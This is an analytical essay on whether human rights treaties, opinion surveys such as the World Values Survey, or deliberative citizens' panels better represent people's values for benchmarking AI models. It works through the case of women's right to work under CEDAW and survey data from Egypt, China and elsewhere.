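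A survey distorted by fear can still distinguish a country where most people favour free expression from one where few do. Suppose that 30% of the people who favour free expression deny it out of fear, and that 5% of those who oppose it claim to favour it. If a fifth of the population favours free expression, the survey reports 18%. If four-fifths do, it reports 57%. A researcher who doesn't know how many people are lying cannot recover the exact figure, but the difference between the two countries is still large. In the earlier invented example of 200 governments, raising the share that endorsed a norm from a fifth to four-fifths raised the ratification rate only from 87% to 93%.

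### What is missing before anyone answers

List experiments can only correct answers to questions that people have been asked. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* reports that the World Values Survey covers more than 120 societies and 94.5% of the world's population, but those figures combine seven waves over several decades. The latest wave, which benchmark designers mostly use, covers 64 countries and territories and more than 80,000 people, according to the International Household Survey Network, which catalogues survey data. No wave has included North Korea or Eritrea.

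In the countries that a survey does reach, the questions may differ. The World Values Survey Association's *Survey Methodology Report* for Egypt lists 35 numbered questions that the local team left out, and gives one explanation for all of them: "Sensitive for security reasons or for cultural reasons". Comparing the numbers with the World Values Survey master questionnaire shows what the team did not ask:

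- whether people have confidence in the army, the police, the courts, the government and elections
- how many officials and journalists are corrupt, and how often people have to pay bribes
- whether the police or the army interfere in people's private lives
- whether the government should have the right to film people in public, read their emails or collect information about them in secret
- whether homosexuality, prostitution and sex outside marriage can be justified

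The report does not mention a government order, so the team may have been protecting its staff and respondents or avoiding offence. But under President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government strictly controlled what outside pollsters could ask, as Research Live's *Vivat vox populi* recounts. *Why Do You Ask?* describes similar limits across most of the Middle East and North Africa, where states restrict who may run surveys, where they may do so, whom they may sample and what they may ask. A team that works under such rules for years can learn which questions to drop without being told.

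IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists the contents of the Chinese data file, which covers 3,036 people. The file includes the questions about homosexuality and government surveillance that Egypt's team omitted, but it has no answers on confidence in the United Nations or the International Criminal Court, or on whether officials count votes fairly or keep opposition candidates off the ballot. A quiz question about what Amnesty International works on (human rights) is also missing, and the file doesn't explain any of these gaps.

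A benchmark built from the WVS therefore has no Egyptian answers on whether a government may read people's email, although the ICCPR protects privacy. Dropping the question for Egypt would leave out one of the issues on which Egyptians and their government might disagree. Using answers from Jordan or Morocco instead would mean guessing what Egyptians think.

Refusals add further uncertainty. Of the 1,671 Egyptian households that interviewers approached, 370 refused and 1,200 people completed the interview. If 60% of those who completed it supported some right, support among them and the refusers together could be anywhere from 46%, if every refuser opposed it, to 69%, if every refuser supported it. Neither extreme is likely, but people who distrust strangers with questionnaires may well view the state differently from those who answer. The team also replaced 17 of its 150 sampling areas for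 security reasons, so the survey probably missed some of the places where people had the most to complain about.

Others take part without giving an opinion. When interviewers asked about confidence in the World Health Organization, 58.5% of Egyptian respondents answered "don't know", according to IHSN. Many of them probably had no view. By contrast, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) shows that all 1,200 respondents in Vietnam gave a substantive answer about how far their country respects human rights. It is unusual for nobody to refuse or be unsure, and it may mean that people gave the answer they thought the interviewer expected.

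### Sincere opinions formed under censorship

People who answer honestly may still hold opinions that their government has shaped. *Endogenous Popularity* tested this in four Russian surveys by giving some respondents information about Putin's popularity. Changing people's beliefs about his popularity changed their own support for him, and list experiments indicated that the change was genuine. A government that controls news about its popularity can therefore create some of the support that surveys measure.

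Censorship can have a similar effect by keeping people from becoming curious. Researchers in Beijing gave university students free software to bypass the state's internet controls. Access alone changed little, because few students used it to look for political news. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news, those students kept reading it afterwards, and their political views changed.

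Opinions in censored countries still count, since voters in democracies are also influenced by what they hear, including partisan television. An honest answer from a censored country is good evidence of what a person believes now, but weaker evidence of what she would believe if she could hear the other side. A researcher has to decide which of these beliefs a model should reflect. Surveys can measure only current beliefs, which is one reason to consider deliberative panels.

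### Do people endorse the rights their governments deny?

Most people in most surveyed countries endorse human rights in general terms. The newest large survey, the *Democracy Perception Index 2026*, covered 94,146 people in 98 countries between March and April 2026 (Aris, 2026, *Global democracy perception of US collapses*). A majority in almost every country considered it very or extremely important for their country to be a democracy, according to Democracy Without Borders. But protecting individual rights and freedoms ranked first as democracy's main purpose in only 9% of countries, while better living standards ranked first in 62%.

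Older surveys find a similar pattern. Open Society Foundations' *Barometer in Context* (2023) polled more than 36,000 people and found that over 70% thought human rights reflected their own values. Fewer people think countries should always obey human rights law. Ipsos' *Global attitudes to human rights* surveyed 24 countries in 2019 and found that 38% thought their country should never break international human rights law. Another 21% would allow breaches in extreme circumstances, and 22% thought the law should be only one factor among others.

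General statements like these are a weak test in a dictatorship, because agreeing with them is safe. China's constitution contains a commitment to human rights, so a Chinese respondent who endorses human rights is not contradicting the government. Questions about conditions at home are an even weaker test. In a 28-country Ipsos poll reported by The Financial (2018), 63% of respondents in China agreed that everyone in their country enjoys the same basic rights, the same share as in Germany and far more than in Italy (28%). The Chinese result may reflect fear, censorship, national pride or a different idea of basic rights, and the poll does not measure how each government behaves.

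Questions about a specific right that a government restricts are more informative. Fear should push people towards the official position, so when they openly disagree with it, they probably mean what they say. In Pew's 2023 survey, for example, support for public criticism of the government was strong in Hong Kong, even though the authorities were by then jailing critics under a national security law.

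Free expression also has strong support in some other places where governments restrict it. *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports support ranging from 54% to 88% across the 33 countries surveyed. Hungary and Venezuela, which V-Dem classed as electoral autocracies when the survey took place in 2024, were near the top with the Scandinavian countries. Support had fallen considerably since 2021 in the United States, Japan and Israel. The kind of government people live under is evidently a poor guide to how much they value free speech.

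Support for free speech often shrinks once people have to give something up. *Who Cares About Free Speech?*, an earlier edition of The Future of Free Speech's survey, found that more than 90% backed free speech in principle, but far fewer would allow particular kinds of offensive speech. Its five lowest-scoring countries were Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan, Malaysia and Tunisia, all of which except Malaysia are parties to the ICCPR. So governments have ratified Article 19 on behalf of some of the publics most enthusiastic about free speech and some of the least.

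Asylum allows a closer comparison because opinion has changed under the same treaty. The 1951 Refugee Convention, which Japan joined in 1981, forbids governments to send refugees back to places where they face persecution. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes Towards Refugees* (2026) found that support in Japan for the principle of offering refuge rose from 23% in 2019 to 64% in 2026. Japan's ratification was therefore a badly misleading sign of public opinion in 2019 and a roughly accurate one in 2026. Support is almost the same in South Korea (44%), which has joined the convention, and Singapore (47%), which has not.

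The mismatch also appears in Japan and South Korea, which are democracies. Surveys do support the claim that many people under authoritarian rule share values found in the treaties, sometimes strongly in the case of free expression. But this support comes from what people said, and a researcher relying on it has to check it for each right and country.

### Majorities and the rights of minorities

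Critics of using surveys as a standard object that majorities may want to deny rights to people they dislike, and free speech surveys give some grounds for this worry. The Business Standard's *People want free speech—for themselves* reports that 75% of people in Pakistan, 73% in Turkey and 47% in Germany thought the government should be able to restrict statements that offend their own religion. A benchmark that used the majority view in Pakistan as its answer key could mark a model down for defending an Ahmadi whose beliefs other Muslims find offensive.

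The objection is right about the answer key, but it doesn't show that the survey was wrong. If three-quarters of people in a country want to restrict a minority's speech, a survey that reports 75% is accurate. How to use that result is a moral question. A researcher can accept it as a fact about what people value without using it to decide what a model should say. She then needs another source for the answer, such as a treaty or a moral argument, and she can no longer claim that her benchmark simply reflects what people think.

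Surveys measure minority opinion poorly, though. A typical national sample of 1,200 people includes about 24 from a group that makes up 2% of the population, so results for that group have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Averaging answers across a country, as GlobalOpinionQA does, then hides the group's views. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree.

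Minorities may also have more reason to hide their views. In the 2020 surveys in China, members of ethnic minorities expressed more support for Xi Jinping than Han Chinese did when asked directly, but about 20 points less in the list experiments. A benchmark that used the direct answers would have recorded some of the people with most to fear from the government as more supportive of Xi than Han Chinese were.

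## Do deliberative panels represent people better than treaties do?

Surveys measure what people think now, whereas a deliberative panel shows what a group of them think after hearing the other side. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents drawn by lot spent three weekends discussing how the county government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they considered issues such as bias, accuracy and the environmental impact of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Nobody elected the 40, and more than 800,000 other residents took no part. The panel can speak for those residents only if the way organisers assembled it gives it that right.

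### How organisers build a panel

National citizens' assemblies, the best-known kind of panel, typically have 100 to 150 members (Chalaye, De Pryck and colleagues, 2025). Each stage in building a panel supports a different claim to represent the people who aren't on it.

1. *Lot.* Organisers invite people at random, so nobody gets a seat through money or party connections. This supports a claim of fairness, because everyone had about the same chance. But many people decline, and those who accept probably care more about politics than those who don't.
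2. *Balancing.* From the people who accept, organisers pick a group that matches the population in traits such as age, gender and education. The panel can then claim to resemble the population in those traits, though not necessarily in others. A religious minority that makes up 2% of a country would on average have two seats out of 100. If organisers did not balance for religion, about one draw in eight would leave it with none.
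3. *Briefing.* Members read background material and question experts, which supports the claim that their judgement is informed. Whoever writes the material can also steer them.
4. *Discussion.* Small groups talk the question through, with a facilitator who makes sure that everyone gets to speak. Members can then claim to have considered the reasons of people unlike themselves.
5. *Decision.* Some panels vote on recommendations, often with a threshold well above half. In a Deliberative Poll, a method developed by James Fishkin at Stanford, members don't have to agree on anything. They answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, and researchers can compare the change with a control group that did not deliberate.

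A panel that goes through all five stages can claim to show what the whole population would think if everyone had done the same. Nobody can check that directly, although organisers could run two panels on the same question and see whether they agree. A panel of 100 people also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points from chance alone, so a vote of 55 to 45 does not show which side most people would take.

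### What AI developers have asked the public

Few of AI developers' public-input projects went through all of these stages. The best known began in 2023, when Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 adults, matched to the US population by age, gender, income and geography, voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

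To choose among these, software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers multiplied the groups' levels of support:

*score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B.*

A statement supported by 95% of one group and 50% of the other would score 0.475, below the cut-off of about 0.72. One supported by 86% of both groups would score 0.74 and pass. This scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but only if the small group votes distinctively enough for the software to identify it. The cut-off had no democratic basis; the researchers set it so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

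About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did equally well in language and mathematics. However, its answers matched American survey opinion slightly less closely, probably because it declined more often to give political opinions. A model can evidently do what the public asks and still resemble the public less, so researchers have to decide whether it should reflect people's own opinions or their opinions about how a model should behave.

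Huang and colleagues trained this model for research, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one of the project's principles, about being accessible to people with disabilities. Participants in the project had voted online on one another's statements without discussing them, and *C3AI* (2025) also describes the process as a voting system.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes an OpenAI project that also surveyed people rather than having them deliberate. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave their reasons. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the rules match people's views, because the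 ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI said it would put some of the proposed changes into the next Model Spec, and postponed or rejected others. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

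Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberation in November 2025 with six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India read briefing materials checked by outside academics and non-profits, questioned experts and talked in small groups about AI agents. They accepted agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks without safeguards, such as having to approve the final step. They also wanted an agent to ask users about their cultural norms. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they preferred this to having the agent infer norms from a user's location or language. This preference is a problem for any benchmark that expects a model to give each user the average opinion of her country. Meta lists the findings but doesn't list any change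 to a model that resulted from them.

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are somewhere between a poll and a panel. Its paper *Democracy and AI* reports six in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. Participants considered trade-offs and disagreements before giving their judgement, and AI software helped to run the discussion. The organisation says that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results, and that its evaluations influenced how models were tuned, but it doesn't name a model that changed.

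Another of its projects came close to producing an answer key. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives took part in a process that generated 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging whether a model is politically biased. Across the political groups, more than 70% of participants agreed on what counts as bias. By contrast, the largest recent exercise was a poll, in which Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI.

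Anthropic and OpenAI each helped choose the questions in their own projects and decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI weighed the public's preferences against its product plans and safety policy before changing anything. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls Anthropic's project and Meta's forums "initial steps", which seems fair.

### A panel for the whole world

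Civil society groups have tried to convene a panel for all of humanity. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought 100 people together online for 68 hours over 11 weeks to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes how a computer first picked 100 points on the map, with more populated places more likely to be picked. China and India got 18 points each, the United States got five, and 49 countries got at least one.

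A local organisation near each point then recruited four to six candidates. A second lottery chose one candidate per point, so that the group roughly matched the world's population in gender, age, education and opinion on climate change.

Roughly 70 to 80 of the 100 members lived under governments that V-Dem classifies as non-democratic, depending on the year and on borderline countries such as Nigeria. Even if India counts as a democracy, at least half did. The panel included 18 people from China, which has never ratified the ICCPR, so in that respect it represented humanity better than the treaty does. But the draw selected no one from Haiti or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change, whereas any state can join a treaty.

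Local recruitment was less random than the selection of locations. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and candidates, but some members knew their recruiters from language courses or civil society work, and others called their recruiters friends. The recruiters had reasons for choosing people they knew. The pandemic ruled out knocking on doors in many places, and a recruiter in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Recruiters in authoritarian countries found it difficult to invite random people to a political event online. A person who accepts such an invitation from a friend may well be unusually trusting, or unusually close to activist groups.

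Members also had little privacy. The local organisation provided internet access, payment and often translation, and its staff were often present during the sessions, along with a facilitator and a notetaker. A member in Cuba or Syria would have had to trust all of them. The evaluators did protect members afterwards by identifying them only by region and withholding the names of some interviewers, because a name could have revealed a member's country.

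Climate change is a fairly safe subject, since most governments say they want to deal with it. A panel on press freedom would be harder to run. A list experiment lets a frightened survey respondent support free newspapers without admitting it to anyone, but in deliberation people are expected to give their reasons aloud. A secret ballot at the end would hide a member's vote but not what she had said in the discussion.

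People can keep quiet for reasons other than fear. Nearly a third of the members had said beforehand that climate change was not a global crisis, yet the evaluators found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. Doubting that climate change is a crisis is milder than denying climate change, and good evidence may have changed some minds. But Curato and colleagues also found that members treated facilitators as teachers and had little chance to question the experts, whose talks were recorded in advance. Some of the doubters may have thought that they were there to learn and shouldn't argue.

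A successor assembly met from January to March 2026 to discuss food and climate change. *The Civic Assembly*, by Global Citizens' Assembly, describes a similar two-stage lottery to choose 105 members, with a limit on seats per country and a target of at least 60 countries. Wilson wrote in *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* that discussions on AI would follow later in the year.

### Why should anyone else accept the result?

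In her 2020 book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the Northwestern philosopher Cristina Lafont sets out the main objection to giving panels power. People outside a panel did not choose its members and cannot remove them, so she asks why they should accept its conclusions. The usual answer is that the members are people like them, but Lafont replies that this is true only when the panel begins.

Suppose 45% of a country thinks the government should be allowed to jail the journalist, and 45 of the panel's 100 members arrive with the same view. After the briefing and discussion, only 20 still hold it. The panel is now better informed than the country, but its opinions no longer match the country's. A citizen who still holds that view can't see the panel as speaking for her, and may suspect that the briefing was one-sided. If she defers to the panel anyway, she is trusting strangers without having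 heard what changed their minds.

Lafont thinks panels can start a public debate, for instance by showing that people turn against a popular policy once they learn more about it, but she objects to letting panels decide in place of everyone else.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good procedures do not amount to public authorisation, even if an AI company writes clear rules and sets up an appeals body, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. A panel that the company convenes, and whose advice it is free to ignore, would not supply that authorisation either.

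Defenders of selection by lot reply that elections are less equal than they look. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power, while elections favour people who are rich, well connected or good at campaigning. She accepts that a panel with real power needs authorisation, but thinks voters can give it by approving the use of panels in general, much as they might approve a constitution without choosing each judge. Members can account for their decisions by publishing their reasons, and they have no political career to protect.

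Panels can also propose a change and leave the final decision to voters. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year.

That solution requires asking voters who are free to say no, and neither Vietnam nor the world as a whole has a process for doing so. *The Global Climate Assembly* notes that countries such as China, which have no history of competitive national elections, might see an elected world body as a threat to their sovereignty. This makes a lottery more practical than an election, but it does not show that anyone authorised the lottery. In a worldwide lottery for a panel of about 100 people, each person would have an equal chance of serving, but that chance would be only about one in 80 million.

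Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a world citizens' assembly on AI that would be independent of AI companies and national governments. Independence would stop a company from controlling the panel, which answers part of Abiri's worry. It would not answer Lafont's objection, because the rest of humanity would still not have chosen the members.

The force of her objection depends on how the panel is used. If a developer trains a chatbot to follow a panel's conclusions, hundreds of millions of users have to live with what a hundred strangers decided, and the objection applies in full. A researcher who reports that 80 of 100 members opposed jailing the journalist is only offering evidence of what people think once they have heard both sides. Because of Lafont's point about resemblance, the researcher still can't claim that the result shows what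 the country thinks today.

### What each can and cannot do

Neither a panel drawn by lot nor an unelected government ratifying a treaty has a mandate from citizens or meets Christiano's conditions for speaking for them. The panel is still better evidence of what people value, at least where its members can speak safely. A retired teacher selected in Lagos, unlike a dictator ratifying a treaty, has no regime to protect and gains nothing by endorsing a norm she rejects.

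Panel organisers have their own interests. The 2021 assembly received nearly $1 million, mostly from foundations, according to Participedia, and a committee of experts chose the question. A treaty's drafters also decide what to include, but there are many of them, often on opposing sides.

Treaties provide much better answers to detailed questions than deliberative panels do. Under one principle in the public's constitution, the model should choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible", which does not settle whether national security can justify jailing a journalist. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The Human Rights Committee has spent decades settling such questions under the ICCPR. Kolt and colleagues cite law's methods for balancing competing interests as one of its advantages.

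A panel could work through hard cases too, but slowly. If a panel spent an hour on each of UDHRBench's 1,124 questions, it would need more than 16 times as long as the 2021 assembly spent on its single question. It would be more realistic to give a panel a few dozen disputed cases, but the researcher would then choose which cases it heard.

Treaties also have formal rules about who may change the text and how. Amending the ICCPR requires so much agreement that its articles have stayed the same since 1966. A new panel could reach a different conclusion next year, but nobody has to convene it or follow what the last one decided. When Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026, it had no duty to consult the Americans whose votes had produced the principle on disability, whereas a government that has joined the ICCPR cannot drop Article 19 so easily.

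## What happens when treaty, survey and panel give different answers?

The treaty and the surveys gave the same answer about the jailed journalist, so a researcher could have used either. They often disagree about women's right to work. Article 11 of CEDAW protects that right, but in several countries that have ratified the treaty, most people say men should get priority when jobs are scarce.

### Scoring one answer against both

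Article 11 obliges governments to give women the same employment opportunities as men, including the same selection criteria. It contains no exception for a recession. The World Values Survey (WVS) asks people whether, when jobs are scarce, "men should have more right to a job than women".

Suppose a model answers "disagree" every time. A researcher who uses the treaty as her answer key would give it a score of 1 in every country, and would give 0 to a model that always agreed. Her scoring goes slightly beyond the text, since Article 11 governs what states do, not what anyone thinks of their actions.

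For the survey score she can use the same measure as GlobalOpinionQA, which is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. Because this model always picks one option, the score depends only on *d*, the share of people who picked that option too:

*distance² = ½ × [log₂(2 ÷ (1 + d)) + (1 − d) + d × log₂(2d ÷ (1 + d))]*

In Brazil, *d* is 0.696. The three terms in the brackets are 0.238, 0.304 and −0.198, which add up to 0.344. Half of that is 0.172, and the distance is the square root of 0.172, or 0.41. The similarity is therefore 0.59.

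The table shows the same calculation for four other parties to CEDAW, along with the survey score of a model that always answers "agree". The percentages are based on the raw counts in IHSN's catalogue and exclude the few people who gave no answer.

| Country | Government today | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Treaty score for "disagree" | Survey score for "disagree" | Survey score for "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
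| Brazil | Democratic | 19% | 11% | 70% | 1 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Ethiopia | Non-democratic | 48% | 2% | 50% | 1 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| China | Non-democratic | 45% | 7% | 48% | 1 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| South Korea | Democratic | 53% | 27% | 20% | 1 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Egypt | Non-democratic | 90% | 5% | 6% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The model that fully meets the treaty's standard scores almost zero among Egyptians. Its average over the five countries is 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the model that would always put men first. That ranking depends heavily on which countries the researcher includes. If Australia and Singapore replaced Egypt and South Korea, the first model would average 0.51 and the second 0.29.

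Democracy doesn't explain the pattern either. South Koreans, who elect their government, are further from the treaty than people in China or Ethiopia. A separate poll reported in Axios' *Global poll* (2020) supports the South Korean result. It found that 52% of South Koreans favoured men, compared with 53% in IHSN's figures.

The data have some weaknesses. Interviewers collected them between 2017 and 2020, and the answer scales differ. The Egyptian file in IHSN's catalogue has five options, merged into three here, while the Chinese one has only three. These are still the latest results that cover all five countries. The European Values Study, a partner project, reports that the wave closed with a final update in April 2024. The World Values Survey started its next wave in January 2024 and planned to run it until 2026, but it lets its national teams analyse the new data before releasing them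 to the public. A few teams, including the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, have already published results for their own countries.

### Who reserved Article 11?

A government that knew its public disagreed with Article 11 could have entered a reservation to it, but none of the five did. The United Nations' official list of parties and reservations to the *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women* shows that Brazil, China and Ethiopia excluded only the clause on settling disputes. South Korea excluded a paragraph on the personal rights of spouses, which covers the choice of a family name and of an occupation, so its reservation concerns work, but only within marriage.

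Egypt's position is less clear. It accepts Article 2, the general duty to outlaw discrimination, only where that does not conflict with Sharia, and this condition might apply to employment. In its reservation on marriage, Egypt also states that a husband must support his wife fully, while she does not have to spend anything on her own support. Anyone who accepts that arrangement has a reason to think an unemployed husband needs a job more than an unemployed wife does. So Egypt's government accepted equal rights at work while defending a view of the family that may explain why nine in ten respondents reject them.

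Seven states mention Article 11 in a reservation or declaration: Australia, Ireland, Malaysia, Malta, Micronesia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Most concern details. Australia, for instance, said it could not yet introduce paid maternity leave nationwide, and Singapore said it needed no further legislation for the minority of women outside its employment law. Malta's goes further by allowing bans on women doing certain work if the aim is to protect their health or a foetus.

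These reservations are a poor guide to public opinion. By IHSN's counts, 77% of respondents in Australia rejected priority for men and 7% supported it, while in Singapore 52% rejected it and 28% supported it. Both publics are much closer to Article 11 than those of Egypt and South Korea, whose governments accepted the article without naming any exception. The United States has not ratified CEDAW, yet Axios reports that 13% of people there favoured men, compared with 79% in India and 75% in the Philippines, which have ratified it.

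### Whose majority is it?

A national percentage combines the answers of people who would gain from a rule with the answers of those who would lose from it. Pew Research Center (2010) found that 92% of Egyptian men said men had more right to a job when jobs were scarce, compared with 58% of Egyptian women. In Jordan the figures were 77% and 56%.

Most of the Egyptian women surveyed agreed, so in Egypt the treaty contradicts the views of most of the people it protects. It does protect women whom men have outvoted, but only the roughly four in ten who did not agree. Someone who still prefers the treaty's answer has to argue that a woman should be able to compete for a job even if most other women think she should step aside. That argument seems good enough to accept, but it is about fairness and not about what Egyptians value.

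### What a panel could add

Perhaps no deliberative panel in any of the five countries has considered this question. Without a panel result, the third score cannot be calculated.

A panel might still be the best way to find out what people mean by their answers. The survey question mixes the idea that men should come first with the idea that whoever supports a family should come first. A respondent thinking of fathers with children to feed may never have considered a widow with three children. Panel members could separate the two ideas, and might settle on a rule that favours the main earner of either sex, which the survey doesn't offer as an answer. That rule might still breach CEDAW, because most main earners in Egypt are men and CEDAW's definition of discrimination covers effects as well as purposes.

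A real discussion is hard to get when opinion is so one-sided. Suppose organisers in Egypt drew members at random and put them in groups of ten. If 5.8% of the population disagrees, about 55% of the groups (0.942¹⁰) would contain nobody who disagrees, and their members would hear the other side only from the briefing papers and invited experts. The organisers could recruit more dissenters, but then the panel would not resemble the country at the start.

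### Do models that resemble more of the world respect rights less?

The conflict also appears when researchers apply both standards to real models. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested five models that are now several generations old. WEIRD is psychologists' shorthand for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, which describes the countries that supply most research subjects. The study worked as follows:

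1. Each model answered the WVS questions repeatedly, as many times as the survey had respondents in the country under comparison.
2. The researchers calculated how similar its answers were to those of people in each country, using a Jensen-Shannon measure like the one above.
3. They ranked the countries by this similarity and compared the order with rankings by wealth, schooling, democracy and so on. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.
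4. Three models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters. If at least two of them said yes, the answer counted as a violation.

| Model | Correlation with countries' level of democracy | Violations: Universal Declaration | Violations: ASEAN declaration | Violations: Arab charter | Violations: African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
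| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Their results support this only when the comparison is with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model overall, was only 0.1 percentage points better than Qwen under the Universal Declaration and scored worst of all the models under the ASEAN declaration. GPT-4 may have had better training. Five models are too few to tell whether resembling more of the world made any of them worse.

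People's own answers in the survey are stronger evidence of a conflict. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said it was never justified for a man to beat his wife. In Tajikistan only 23% said so, and most of the rest chose an answer between "never" and "always". To match Tajik opinion, a model would sometimes have to excuse the beating. Yet Tajikistan joined CEDAW in 1993, and the United Nations lists no reservation for it.

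Some of the violations look doubtful. One survey question asks how often the authorities in the respondent's country keep opposition candidates from running. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of the right to take part in government. Saying that a government breaks a rule doesn't imply approval, and in many countries the answer would be correct. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so three of the tested models also judged their own answers.

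To check the models' verdicts, two of the researchers classified 150 answers by hand and agreed on 88% of them. Most of their disagreements concerned gender equality and discrimination. For example, they disagreed on whether saying that you would not want drug addicts or demobilised fighters as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a personal preference. An expert on the Declaration settled the disagreements, and the models' verdicts matched the final ones 91% of the time. The models made most of their mistakes on the cases that had divided the researchers. The rights score is therefore least reliable on questions about equality, where it also conflicts most with the surveys.

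### Comparing the three standards

Each standard has strengths that the others lack.

| Test | Treaty | Opinion survey | Deliberative panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Some, where an elected government ratified | None: respondents give opinions, not mandates | None, unless voters or a parliament approved the panel's role |
| Coverage of people | Almost everyone, but only through governments | Samples from dozens of countries, with some countries and questions missing | Usually 100 to 150 people, often from one country |
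| Sincerity | Weak, because joining costs a government little | Fairly good on safe subjects, doubtful on criticism of rulers | Good where members can speak safely, poor where they cannot |
| Discussion | Years of it, among diplomats | None | Extensive, though organisers choose the briefing |
| Protection of minorities | Strong in the text | Weak: the majority decides, and samples of small groups are tiny | Members can hear minority views, but a small group may have no seat |
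| Ability to change | Slow: amendment is hard, so interpretation does most of the work | Easy: each new wave can differ | Easy, but only if somebody convenes a new panel |

How much each test matters depends on the purpose, so adding up the cells is the wrong way to choose between the treaty, survey and panel. Predicting how Egyptians will react to a chatbot requires coverage and sincerity, but in deciding what the chatbot should tell a woman who has lost her job to a less qualified man, protecting her should matter more.

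### Treaty norms as a floor

A natural compromise is to use treaties as a minimum and surveys for everything above it. The model would never say that men deserve the jobs, but it could follow local opinion on how long parental leave should last. Zhou and colleagues propose something similar, training models on both written human rights principles and public feedback, though they expect this to resolve the tension only partly.

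Anyone who uses the treaty as a floor assumes that its norms are right, or at least that breaking them is worse than ignoring a majority. They also assume that someone can say which norms the floor includes. If it includes only the bans on torture and slavery, the jobs question is settled by survey, and the Egyptian majority's view prevails. If it includes all of CEDAW, it covers stereotypes about the sexes as well as hiring, so little about men and women is left to settle by survey.

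On this item, the survey would have almost no influence left. With "agree" ruled out, a model would match Egyptian opinion most closely by dividing its answers between "neither" and "disagree" in the same proportion as the Egyptians who chose those options. Its similarity to Egyptian opinion would still be only 0.13.

A floor means overruling the people who reject a norm in it, here nine in ten Egyptians and about half of South Koreans. Sometimes that is the purpose. But a researcher who adopts a floor should say so, and should not describe the result as a balance between these people's values and the treaty's.

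### Separate scores

She could instead report the two scores separately. The model that always disagrees would score 1 on the treaty and 0.08 on Egyptian opinion. This approach assumes very little and keeps every respondent and state in the results.

The two numbers need to be comparable, though. The WVS uses multiple-choice questions, and a model's rights score can change when it answers in its own words. Samway and colleagues compared eleven models with four human annotators on 20 of their scenarios. When everyone used the five-point scale, no model differed significantly from the humans. In open-ended answers, nine did, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions on rights more readily than the humans. A model might therefore look closer to both standards on a multiple-choice test than it is in conversation.

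Separate scores also only postpone the decision. The model in Cairo has to give the woman some answer, and its developer must choose which score to raise. If the developer doesn't publish that choice, users lose their say without knowing it, because they see two accurate scores but not which one the developer chose.

### Counting only norms that democracies ratified or surveys support

A researcher could also keep the treaties but accept only norms that have some popular backing, for example by requiring that democracies have ratified them. Article 11 passes easily, since almost every democracy has joined CEDAW. So do most norms in the main human rights treaties, which democracies have joined in large numbers. The filter would therefore leave the answer key mostly unchanged, but the key's justification would now rest on ratification by democracies.

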